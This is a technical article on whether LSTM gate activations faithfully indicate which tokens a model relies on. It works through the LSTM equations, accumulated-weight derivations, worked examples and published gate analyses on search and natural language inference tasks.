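# LSTM Gate Activations as Evidence of Which Tokens a Model Relies On

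## How LSTM gates work and why they are read as signs of importance

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the design in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), and it later became a standard tool for processing language. At each word, the network computes three sets of numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, which scale what enters the memory, what stays in it, and what the rest of the network receives from it. Many researchers have taken a large gate value as a sign that the word matters to the prediction. Judging that inference requires knowing what the gates multiply and defining "matters" in a way that can be tested experimentally.

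### From text to hidden states

Before a network processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table then gives each token an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training sets these numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. The symbol $x_t$ denotes the embedding of the token at position $t$.

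A recurrent network goes through the embeddings in order. At each step it combines $x_t$ with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the vector it produced one step earlier, to give a new hidden state $h_t$. In the simplest kind,

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b),$$

where the matrices $W_h$ and $W_x$ and the vector $b$ are learned and stay the same at every position, and tanh squashes each entry to a value between −1 and 1. After the last token the hidden state carries some trace of the whole text, and a classifier can work from it.

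Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training passes an error signal backwards from the output, and each step back multiplies the signal by a factor. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that when these factors stay below 1, the signal shrinks exponentially. With a factor of 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains after a hundred steps. The network then has little chance of learning that an early word decides the answer.

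Their remedy was a memory unit whose value carries over from step to step with a fixed weight of 1, so that the signal does not shrink on its way back. This unit alone has another problem, which they called the input weight conflict. The same incoming weight has to store some inputs and ignore others, so training pushes it in opposite directions. They therefore added an input gate, a multiplier that varies with the context, to protect the stored contents from "perturbation by irrelevant inputs". An output gate protects other units from memory contents that are currently irrelevant.

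Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate three years later, in *Learning to Forget* (2000). They found that on a continuous stream, with no marked points for resetting the network, the memory could grow without limit until the network broke down. The forget gate lets the network learn to clear its own memory.

### The equations

Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, write the modern LSTM as six equations, which in a slightly different order are:

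$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{ih}h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fh}h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{oh}h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_{cx}x_t + W_{ch}h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

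The first three lines compute the input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$, which have the same form but separate weights. Because $h_{t-1}$ enters each sum, the same word gets different gate values in different sentences. The fourth line computes the content vector $\tilde{c}_t$, the new material that can be added to the cell state at this token. It has the form of a simple recurrent network's hidden state, and its entries can be negative. The fifth line multiplies the old cell state $c_{t-1}$ by the forget gate and the content vector by the input gate, then adds the results to get the new cell state $c_t$, the network's internal memory. The last line multiplies a squashed copy of the cell state by the output gate to get the hidden state $h_t$, which goes to the next time step, any layers above and the classifier.

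Suppose one unit has a cell state of 2, and at the next token its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.8 and the content is −0.5. The new cell state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 1.4. If the output gate is 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1.4), or about 0.44. An LSTM layer has hundreds of such units, so each token has hundreds of input-gate values, which can differ from one another.

LSTM implementations differ in small ways. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) takes as its standard a version with peephole connections, which also feed the cell state into the gates. The paper describes the gated recurrent unit (GRU) too, a simpler variant that merges the input and forget gates into one. For text, researchers often use a BiLSTM, which runs two LSTMs over the same sentence in opposite directions and joins their hidden states at each token.

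### Where gated recurrence is in use

Most large language models now use the Transformer, which has no recurrence and lets each token draw directly on other tokens through learned attention weights. LSTMs are still used in forecasting. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-layer LSTM at the core of the system that produces river forecasts for Google's FloodHub. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) presents the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' own LSTM for daily river flow worldwide. *TiRex-2* (2026), a general model for forecasting time series, consists of twelve blocks of xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM.

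Gates have also come back into language models because the computation that Transformer attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, whereas a recurrent memory has a fixed size. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026), which Hochreiter co-wrote, surveys the current family, including xLSTM, Mamba and the DeltaNet models. Most of them control their memory with some form of forget gate. One member of the family, Kimi Delta Attention, fills 69 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the November 2026 update, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69.

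These newer models store a matrix where an LSTM stores a vector, and some of their gates behave differently. For example, the input gate of the mLSTM, one of the two xLSTM block types, is exponential, so it can exceed 1. Findings about LSTM gates may therefore not hold for these models.

### The tasks and measures

Much of the research on gate values and importance uses natural language inference. The network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the relation between them. Given the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is making music" follows (entailment), "The man is asleep" cannot be true (contradiction), and "The man is famous" may or may not be true (neutral). The task is useful for studying importance because a single word often determines the label.

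*Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes the two large English datasets that dominate natural language inference. The Stanford corpus (SNLI) draws only on image captions, while the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI) covers ten genres, including fiction, letters and telephone speech. Only five of the ten appear in MultiNLI's training set, so it has one test set for those five (in-domain) and another for the rest (cross-domain).

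Accuracy is the usual score on both datasets, and random guessing gets a third of the answers right. Among the MultiNLI baselines that Chen and colleagues quote, a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, reaches 64.8% in-domain and a BiLSTM reaches 66.9%. This small gap of 2.1 points is a useful yardstick for any gain from changing the gates.

Other experiments use language modelling, the task of predicting each token from those before it. The measure there is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

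$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that spread its bets evenly over $k$ words at every position would have a perplexity of $k$, so when Levy and colleagues report 83.9 for a medium-sized LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark, that is equivalent to an even choice among about 84 words.

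### Three versions of the gate reading

The gate reading is the inference from the size of a gate's values at a token to how much the prediction relies on that token. Each gate gives its own version:

- A large input gate means that the network stored the token.
- A low forget gate means that the token displaced earlier memory.
- A large output gate means that the network used its state at the token.

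In each case, people then infer that the token was important. A gate is a vector, so getting one number per token means condensing it, often to its Euclidean length, called the gate norm. Chen and colleagues tried this with all three gates, weighting the tokens of a sentence by the norm of $i_t$, of $1 - f_t$ or of $o_t$. Subtracting the forget gate from 1 makes heavy forgetting count as high importance. They said they were inspired by human memory, because people who have read a sentence remember only the important parts.

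These readings can conflict because the three gates have their own weights. A token may have a large input gate and a forget gate close to 1, which would make it important by the first reading and unimportant by the second. Those two readings are equivalent only in designs like the GRU, where a single gate controls both writing and forgetting, so more writing necessarily means more forgetting.

Much of the appeal of reading gates as signs of importance comes from the word "gate". Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote of units that "open and close access", which suggests a gate that opens for the important words. This picture is accurate when the input gate is zero, because, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, no activation can then get into the memory. But a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, and reading gates this way mostly involves comparing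 intermediate values, say 0.4 at one token and 0.6 at another. The picture of an open or closed gate is not much help in interpreting those differences.

The phrase "irrelevant inputs" in the 1997 paper describes the gate's intended purpose, and it refers to relevance to the contents of one memory cell, which is narrower than relevance to the network's final answer. Training adjusts the gate weights only to reduce prediction error and does not directly reward a gate for being high at the tokens that matter and low at the rest. Gates in a trained network might still behave that way, but this has to be tested.

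In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 papers and listed "LSTM gating signals" among six common operations that enable explanations, alongside attention and derivative-based saliency. They write that "there may also be information present in the outputs of the gates", and that researchers can apply the other operations to the gating signals to help work out which features matter. This is more cautious than reading gate values directly as signs of importance, because the values still need another method to interpret them.

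### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

A prediction relies on a token if changing or removing that token, while keeping the rest of the text the same, would change the output. The output is best taken as the model's score and not just its final label, since a probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the label. In the review "The plot is not dull", deleting "not" should change a sentiment classifier's score a lot, and deleting "The" should hardly change it.

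The definition is incomplete because the size of the change depends on what replaces the token. Deleting the token may leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. Redundancy is also a problem. If a review says "dreadful" twice, removing either one may do nothing while removing both reverses the prediction, so testing one word at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

Tests of explanations often follow this definition fairly closely. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe one such test, called erasure. The experimenter deletes the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and expects the model's decision to change, or deletes the lowest-ranked tokens and expects it to stay the same. They trace such tests to the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently, which they say they do not necessarily endorse.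 The doubled "dreadful" violates this assumption.

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly want to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The system would help people make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached that answer.

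They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Suppose a plot of input-gate norms peaks at "terrible" and dips at "the". It looks right because the reader already knows which words carry sentiment in English, but that knowledge doesn't come from the network. The plot is therefore evidence only that reading the gates as signs of importance is plausible. To learn whether that reading is faithful, someone has to intervene on the tokens or the gates and see how the output changes.

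Gate values take part in the model's computation, so nobody has to construct them afterwards. Danilevsky and colleagues classify them as "self-explaining" methods, which take the explanation from information the model emits while making its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against giving explanations extra credit for this reason. They argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs to be verified, and their example is attention, which researchers had treated as interpretable by design until a series of experiments cast doubt on it.

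They also reject all-or-nothing verdicts. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails, and a single counterexample is little evidence of whether a method is good enough to use. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. How to measure that is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A result for or against gate values therefore has to be interpreted together with the test that produced it.

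## What the LSTM equations allow a gate value to show

The six LSTM equations define exactly how a gate value enters the output. We can therefore answer part of the question without an experiment, by deriving what else must be true for a large gate value to mean a large effect.

### Unrolling the cell state

The derivation uses only the cell update, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, applied over and over. Suppose the memory starts empty, with $c_0 = 0$. Then

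$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= i_1 \odot \tilde{c}_1\\
c_2 &= f_2 \odot i_1 \odot \tilde{c}_1 + i_2 \odot \tilde{c}_2\\
c_3 &= f_3 \odot f_2 \odot i_1 \odot \tilde{c}_1 + f_3 \odot i_2 \odot \tilde{c}_2 + i_3 \odot \tilde{c}_3
\end{aligned}
$$

Each step multiplies everything already in the sum by the new forget gate and adds one term for the new token. For a text of any length this gives

$$
c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j^t \odot \tilde{c}_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k .
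$$

Levy and colleagues call this an element-wise weighted sum. The vector $w_j^t$, the weight of token $j$ at time $t$, is the token's input gate multiplied by every later forget gate up to time $t$. The newest token has no later forget gates, so its weight is just its input gate. The same expansion had appeared a year earlier in *Recurrent Additive Networks* (Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2017) and *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017).

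The expansion is exact for any weights, trained or random. It is a sum of content vectors, which Lee and colleagues point out is different from a sum of inputs. The content vector at "good" depends on both the embedding of "good" and the hidden state left by the words before it.

### An example with three tokens

Take a single unit and three tokens, with these values:

| Token | Input gate | Forget gate | Content | Accumulated weight after token 3 | Contribution to cell state |
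|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | any value | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.0405 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | −0.243 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The final cell state is −0.0825. Token 2 makes the largest contribution because its content is large, even though it has the smallest input gate and, after allowing for later forgetting, the smallest accumulated weight. The input gates rank the three tokens in exactly the reverse order of their contributions.

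The forget-gate version of the gate reading treats heavy forgetting as a sign of importance, and it does rank token 2 above token 3. But it does so because token 2 erased half of what token 1 had stored, which is not the same as being important. At token 1, the forget gate multiplies an empty memory, so its value has no effect.

Even a token's contribution does not exactly measure the model's reliance on it. Removing token 2 while keeping the other gates and contents fixed gives a cell state of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.201. The change is 0.2835, more than the 0.243 in the table, because removing token 2 also removes its forget gate, which had erased part of token 1's contribution. In a real network, the gates and content at token 3 would change too.

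### What a gate value leaves out

The most obvious omission from a gate value is the size and sign of the content it multiplies. A large input gate stores almost nothing when the content is close to zero, and two tokens with equal gates and opposite contents can cancel each other out. A network could learn to ignore "the" by giving it a small content vector and leaving the input gate high, and a plot of gate norms would then mark "the" as a stored word.

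Something very similar happens in BERT, a Transformer whose attention also multiplies weights by vectors. BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it scales and found that the separator contributes little, because its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also discounts common words mainly through the vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight. This doesn't prove that LSTMs do the same, but it shows that training can reduce a token's contribution through the vectors, which a reading of the weights alone would miss.

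An input gate value also does not reflect later forgetting. If a unit's forget gate stays at 0.9, a token's contribution to the cell state shrinks to a quarter after about thirteen more tokens, which cancels a fourfold difference between two input gates. At 0.99, the same loss takes almost 140 tokens. An input gate value therefore means little unless the later forget gates are also known. Murdoch and Szlam encountered this problem when they scored words by how much the cell state changed as the network read them. The scores did not account for later forget gates, and many of the flagged words were false positives.

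A forget gate value also has to be interpreted together with the rest of the cell. In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) trained small LSTMs to carry information across irrelevant filler tokens and saw the average forget gate on the filler rise in a successful run. They caution that this average does not determine whether the state is preserved, because the input gate and content can still overwrite it and the output gate also affects the hidden state. They therefore also measured how far the hidden state moved at each token.

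Then there is the route from the cell state to the answer. Suppose a classifier reads the last hidden state, at position $T$, and puts weight $v_n$ on unit $n$. Leaving out any constant term, its score is

$$
s = \sum_{n} v_n \, o_{T,n} \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{j,n}^{T}\,\tilde{c}_{j,n}\Big).
$$

A unit with $v_n$ near zero contributes almost nothing directly to this score, however wide its input gate was open at some token, but a gate norm treats it the same as any other unit. Because of the tanh, a token's effect also depends on what the cell already holds from other tokens. Adding 0.5 to a cell at 0 raises the tanh by 0.46, while adding it to a cell at 3 raises the tanh by only 0.003, about 150 times less.

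The last omission is the hardest to account for. A token changes the hidden state, and the hidden state enters every gate and the content vector at the next step. In "The film was not good", the network might compute a negative content at "good" only because "not" came before it. The expansion would then attribute all of that content to "good", and "not" might appear to contribute nothing. For a network with a single unit, the full effect of one cell state on the next is

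$$
\frac{dc_t}{dc_{t-1}} = f_t + \Big(c_{t-1}\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \tilde{c}_t\frac{\partial i_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + i_t\frac{\partial \tilde{c}_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\Big)\, o_{t-1}\big(1-\tanh^2 c_{t-1}\big).
$$

The accumulated weight keeps the first term, $f_t$, and drops everything in the large brackets.

The dropped part can be large. In *h-detach*, Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) split the gradient that trains an LSTM in a similar way. The part that runs along the cell state stays bounded over a text of given length. The rest passes through the recurrent weight matrices, and its size is a polynomial in those weights whose order grows with the number of steps. When the weights are large, this part is much larger than the cell-state part. To counter this, they blocked the gradient through the hidden state at random steps during training. On a task that required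 reproducing a sequence after a 300-step delay, accuracy reached about 82% at best with ordinary training and 100% with blocking.

These are gradients with respect to the network's weights, so they don't measure how much a trained network relies on a token. They do show that the hidden-state path can dominate. The remedy also mildly supports using accumulated weights, because it worked by protecting the cell-state path, which Kanuparthi and colleagues found to carry the long-range information.

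### A token that matters and contributes nothing

Even if the gates depend only on the current token and not on the hidden state, a token can influence the output by erasing information from the cell state. A small constructed network shows how much a token's contribution can therefore differ from the model's reliance on it.

Fan and colleagues used a task in which each sequence has two informative tokens, each 0 or 1, among filler tokens, and the label depends on whether the two differ. Two units are enough to solve it. At a 1, unit A has forget gate 0, input gate 1 and content 1. At any other token, its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0, so its memory carries over. Unit B does the same for 0s. Real gates can approach these values but not reach them. By the end, A holds 1 if a 1 has occurred, and B holds 1 if a 0 has occurred. Their sum is 2 if the informative tokens differ and 1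 if they are equal.

When both tokens are 1, the later 1 erases what the earlier 1 wrote and writes the same value again, so the earlier token has an accumulated weight of zero and contributes nothing to the final cell state. Yet changing the earlier token to a 0 flips the label, while changing it to a filler token does not, so whether the model appears to rely on it depends on the replacement. The later token contributes exactly 1 in all four possible cases, even though changing it from 0 to 1 or back always flips the label.

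Here the norm of the raw input gates correctly identifies both informative tokens, with a value of 1 at each and 0 at the filler, while the more refined accumulated weight misses one of them. Corrections to the gate reading can therefore make it worse in particular networks. Fan and colleagues found that minLSTM, a simplified LSTM whose gates depend only on the current token, solved this task perfectly in every run once 40% of the training examples had the two tokens near the end. It is unknown whether minLSTM learned anything like units A and B.

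### The same function with different gates

The next argument is derived from the equations and is not a published result. It concerns whether the size of a gate is a fact about what the network computes.

What reaches memory from a token is the product of input gate and content. In one unit, lower the input gate's bias by $\ln 2$ and double all the weights and the bias that produce the content. The sigmoid and tanh then give

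$$
i' = \frac{i}{2-i}, \qquad \tilde{c}' = \frac{2\tilde{c}}{1+\tilde{c}^2}.
$$

When $i$ and $\tilde{c}$ are both small, the gate is almost halved and the content almost doubled. For example, a gate of 0.05 and a content of 0.1 become about 0.0256 and 0.198, so their product changes only from 0.0050 to 0.0051. The cell state therefore hardly changes, and neither do the hidden state, the later gates or the prediction.

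The adjustment can reverse the order of tokens by gate norm. Suppose a layer has two units, and the input gates are (0.10, 0.02) at "dull" and (0.04, 0.08) at "plot". The norms are 0.102 and 0.089, so "dull" ranks first. Adjusting the first unit changes the gates to about (0.053, 0.02) and (0.020, 0.08), with norms of 0.056 and 0.083, so "plot" now ranks first. If the contents in the first unit are no larger than 0.1, the amounts written to memory change by about 5% at most. With gates and contents ten times smaller, the order still reverses, and the change falls to about half a percent.

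So two networks can make nearly the same predictions in nearly the same way and still differ in which word has the larger gate value. Training might tend to produce one rather than the other, but someone would have to show that it tends to produce the one whose gate values track importance.

The trick fails for units whose content is near 1 or −1, because that content cannot double. It also fails in the GRU, where the same gate controls forgetting, and it is only approximate. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes to a network's parameters that leave its function exactly as it was. For ordinary feedforward networks with tanh units, under certain conditions, the only such changes are reordering the units and flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The LSTM counterparts of both leave every gate norm the same. The approximate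 trick does change gate norms, and it matters most in units whose gates are nearly closed.

### How much of the work the gates do

None of this makes gates unimportant to the network. Levy and colleagues tested what an LSTM loses without them, and without several other parts, on four tasks. They took existing systems, replaced only the LSTMs, and kept settings that other researchers had tuned for the full LSTM. This puts the simplified versions at a disadvantage. (They made one exception, a lower learning rate for the version without gates in translation, where the default made training blow up.)

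The first simplification removes the recurrent content layer, so the content becomes a linear function of the current input, $\tilde{c}_t = W_{cx}x_t$. The second also drops the output gate. The third keeps the linear content and removes the hidden state from the gates. The last removes the gates and the memory cell, which leaves a simple recurrent network.

| Version | Penn Treebank, medium (perplexity) | Penn Treebank, large (perplexity) | BiDAF (F1) | DrQA (F1) | Parsing (labelled score) | Translation (BLEU) |
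|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| No recurrent content layer | 80.5 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| Also no output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| No recurrent content layer, no hidden state in gates | 83.3 | 82.9 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 73.3 | 66.5 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

Lower is better for perplexity and higher for the rest. BiDAF and DrQA are question-answering systems, and F1 measures how far their answers overlap with the correct ones. The parsing score is the percentage of words that the parser attaches to the right word with the right label. BLEU measures overlap between the system's English-to-German translations and reference translations.

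Removing the gates reduces performance a great deal in language modelling and translation, and less in parsing. Performance drops little or not at all without the recurrent content layer, and on Penn Treebank it improves. Levy and colleagues conclude that the weighted sum is the main source of the LSTM's power in language tasks. Lee and colleagues had reached much the same result with a network that has neither the recurrent content layer nor the output gate. That network had about two-thirds as many recurrent parameters as an LSTM, and its perplexity on Google's billion-word benchmark was 47.9, compared with 47.5 for the LSTM.

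The ablations compare whole architectures, each trained from scratch. They show that a network needs some way of weighting its memory, but not that the tokens with the largest gates are the ones it needs. The version without gates also lacks the whole memory cell, so the drop in performance isn't due to the gate values alone.

The ablations also remove one objection to reading gate values as evidence of which tokens a model relies on, at least in a network with one layer. When the content is a linear function of the current input, the content of "good" can't include information about an earlier "not". But the Penn Treebank models have two layers, and the inputs to the upper layer are hidden states from the lower one, which already mix the current word with earlier words.

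In *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) introduce minLSTM, which goes further than the ablations by removing the output gate, both tanh functions, and the gates' and content's dependence on the hidden state. They report results competitive with much newer models and argue in minLSTM's defense that stacked layers can recover the dependence on earlier states.

How far that goes depends on the task. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reviews results on state tracking, the ability to update a record through a long series of changes, like following a ball under cups as someone swaps them. Classical nonlinear recurrent networks can do this by applying each change to their hidden state, but early linear ones such as Mamba cannot in general, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. The four tasks of Levy and colleagues may not need much state tracking. On tasks that do, a token's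 main effect could be to change how the network processes later tokens, and the accumulated weight leaves out that effect.

### Accumulated weights as a picture of memory

Levy and colleagues also plotted the norms of the accumulated weights in their simplified networks, using one square for each pair of words and darker squares for larger norms. The current word always has the largest norm. For earlier words, the pattern depends on the task. In the language model, the weights on common function words such as articles and prepositions soon fade, while those on rare words that signal the topic persist over very long distances. In the dependency parser, the weights on function words that help determine the syntax tend to persist, and the weight on the head word of a phrase often lasts until the phrase ends.

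These plots are some of the more appealing evidence for interpreting gate values, partly because the same kind of word is weighted differently in the two tasks, which would not happen if the model always ignored function words. Still, the plots leave out the contents that the gates act on, and their match with a reader's sense of grammar is evidence only that the interpretation is plausible. Levy and colleagues describe the plots as a coarse view and only a glimpse of what the model captures.

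*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) provides a partial check for the language model. It measured the effect of deleting words from the context of an LSTM language model on Penn Treebank. Deleting either content words or function words five tokens before the target made predictions noticeably worse, but beyond twenty tokens only deleting content words did. These results agree with the plots about broad classes of words. They are weaker support for reading the weight on any single word, because the deletions covered whole classes at once and the effects were averaged over the text.

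The plots resemble attention heatmaps, and Levy and colleagues call the LSTM's memory a "cousin" of self-attention. They also list three differences, each of which affects what the plots can show. One is that the LSTM's accumulated weight is a vector, with a separate weighted sum for every unit, whereas attention typically uses a single number per token. Reducing the vector to a norm discards the information about which units kept the token.

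The LSTM also builds up its sum one step at a time, so its computation grows linearly with the length of the text. Building the sum this way also means that the accumulated weight on a word can only fall as the model reads on. Unlike an attention weight, it cannot return to full strength when an early word becomes useful, so a low weight may reflect distance as much as irrelevance.

Attention weights sum to one, so each is a share of the total, but the accumulated weights in an LSTM have no fixed sum and can add up to as much as the number of tokens in the text. In the three-token example, they add up to 1.275. The memory in a GRU is a weighted average, so its weights can be read as shares.

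Newer gated models contain the same product of gates. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) rewrites Mamba, Griffin and RWKV as forms of implicit attention. An earlier formulation for Mamba covered only the recurrent core. The 2024 formulation also includes the surrounding parts of the layer, among them a further gate and a short convolution, and it produced better explanations than the earlier version in tests on images and text. The improvement fits the LSTM derivation, in which the weight on a token is only one of several factors between the token and the output.

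### Which steps of the inference hold

The algebra gives the gate reading one solid result, and it works in one direction only. The entries of the content vector lie between −1 and 1, and later forget gates can only shrink what a token stored. In every unit, then, the token's contribution to the cell state is no larger than its input gate, and for the whole vector

$$
\lVert w_j^t \odot \tilde{c}_j \rVert \le \lVert i_j \rVert .
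$$

A very small input-gate norm therefore guarantees a small direct contribution, but a large norm does not guarantee a large one. In the example, token 2 came close to its limit of 0.3, while token 1 reached less than a twentieth of its limit of 0.9. The guarantee is also hard to use in practice because it needs nearly all the units to be nearly closed. With 300 units at 0.5, the norm is about 8.7, and the contribution could be anything below that. The guarantee does not hold in models like minLSTM, where nothing limits the content, and it never covers a token's effect on later gates or on memories already stored.

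The forget-gate version rests on the fact that a low value removes old memory. The amount removed, $(1 - f_t) \odot c_{t-1}$, also depends on what was stored, and removing something useless may have no effect on the answer. The output-gate version is weakest when a classifier reads only the last hidden state. The output gate at the last token scales what has been stored from every token, and the output gates at earlier tokens affect the answer only through later gates and contents. The output-gate version makes more sense when the model averages the hidden states of all the tokens, as it did when Chen and colleagues used gate norms as weights.

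For large gate values to indicate which tokens matter, a trained network has to meet conditions that the equations don't impose. The contents the gates scale must be similar in size from token to token, or larger where the gates are larger. Forgetting must reduce each token's contribution by roughly the same proportion, and the output must depend on the units with large gates. Effects through the hidden state must be small or follow the same order across tokens as the gate values.

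## Gate values observed in trained networks

The equations do not determine whether trained networks meet these conditions. Several groups have plotted the gate values of trained networks, or averaged them by kind of word, and drawn conclusions about which tokens are important. Most looked at the raw values of one gate at a time, not the accumulated weights shown in Levy and colleagues' heatmaps.

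### Low input gates in a search encoder

Palangi, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Sentence Embedding Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, trained two LSTMs for web search, one to turn a query into a vector and the other to turn a document's title into a vector. They trained on 200,000 pairs from the logs of a commercial search engine, each pairing a query with a title that a user had clicked. Training raised the similarity between the vectors of the query and the clicked title relative to the similarity between the query and four randomly drawn titles.

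They then plotted the 32 cells of each network for the query "hotels in shanghai" and the title "shanghai hotels accommodation hotel in shanghai discount and reservation". Most input gates were very small at "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation". They concluded that the input gates pick out important words and attenuate unimportant ones, so these three words do not affect the similarity between the title and the query.

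This network is well suited to reading input gates because Palangi and colleagues removed the forget gate from the version they analysed. They reset every cell to zero before each new text and thought forgetting would add little. Without the forget gate, the cell update is $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, so a token's accumulated weight is its input gate, and no later token can shrink it.

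Their explanation is harder to accept because the title network reads only the title, so its gates cannot respond to what a query leaves out. If the gates are low at "discount" for the query "hotels in shanghai", they are just as low for "shanghai hotel discount", where the word matters. It is also odd that Palangi and colleagues list three content words as having low gates but not "in" or "and".

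They also extracted keywords, and this analysis did not use gate values. They took the ten cells that were most active at the end of the text and counted how many of them changed their hidden activation sharply at each word. The counts come from a separate bidirectional model, which gives one count per reading direction:

| Word | Cells, left to right | Cells, right to left |
|---|---|---|
| shanghai | – | 4 |
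| hotels | 4 | 6 |
| accommodation | 3 | 5 |
| hotel | 8 | 4 |
| in | 1 | 5 |
| shanghai | 8 | 1 |
| discount | 5 | 7 |
| and | 3 | 5 |
| reservation | 4 | – |

The first word in each direction has no count because every cell changes from its initial value of zero at that word. Palangi and colleagues called a word a keyword if more than four of the ten cells responded to it in both directions. In this title, only "discount" meets that criterion, although it is one of the three words that the input gates were supposed to suppress.

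The two analyses conflict but don't strictly contradict each other, since the gate values and the counts come from different networks. A hidden activation can also change because the output gate opens, even if nothing new has been stored in memory. Still, at least one of the analyses is a poor guide to what the title encoder relies on. Palangi and colleagues did not delete "discount" to check whether the title's similarity to the query changed.

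### Stop words, content words and "not"

*Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM* (Wang and Jiang, 2015) plots gate values for only three hand-picked examples, but supports them with averages over more data. Its network, the match-LSTM, reads the hypothesis of an SNLI pair one word at a time. The input at each word is the hypothesis word's hidden state joined to an attention-weighted average of the premise's hidden states, which gives more weight to the premise words that best match the current one. A gate at "cat" therefore controls how much of a comparison between "cat" and the premise the network stores. The network predicts the label from the last hidden state alone. The version plotted has 150 units and an accuracy of 85.7%.

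The input gates averaged 0.287 for stop words such as articles and prepositions (standard deviation 0.084) and 0.347 for content words (0.116). The word "not" averaged 0.444 (0.104). Wang and Jiang took these averages to confirm that the network distinguishes important word matches from unimportant ones.

The two classes overlap a great deal. If the values are roughly normal and the standard deviations describe the variation between tokens, the probability that a random content word has a higher gate than a random stop word is

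$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.347 - 0.287}{\sqrt{0.116^2 + 0.084^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.42) \approx 0.66,
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about two times in three, and a coin would be right half the time. The word "not" stands out more. It would beat a random stop word 88% of the time and a random content word 73% of the time.

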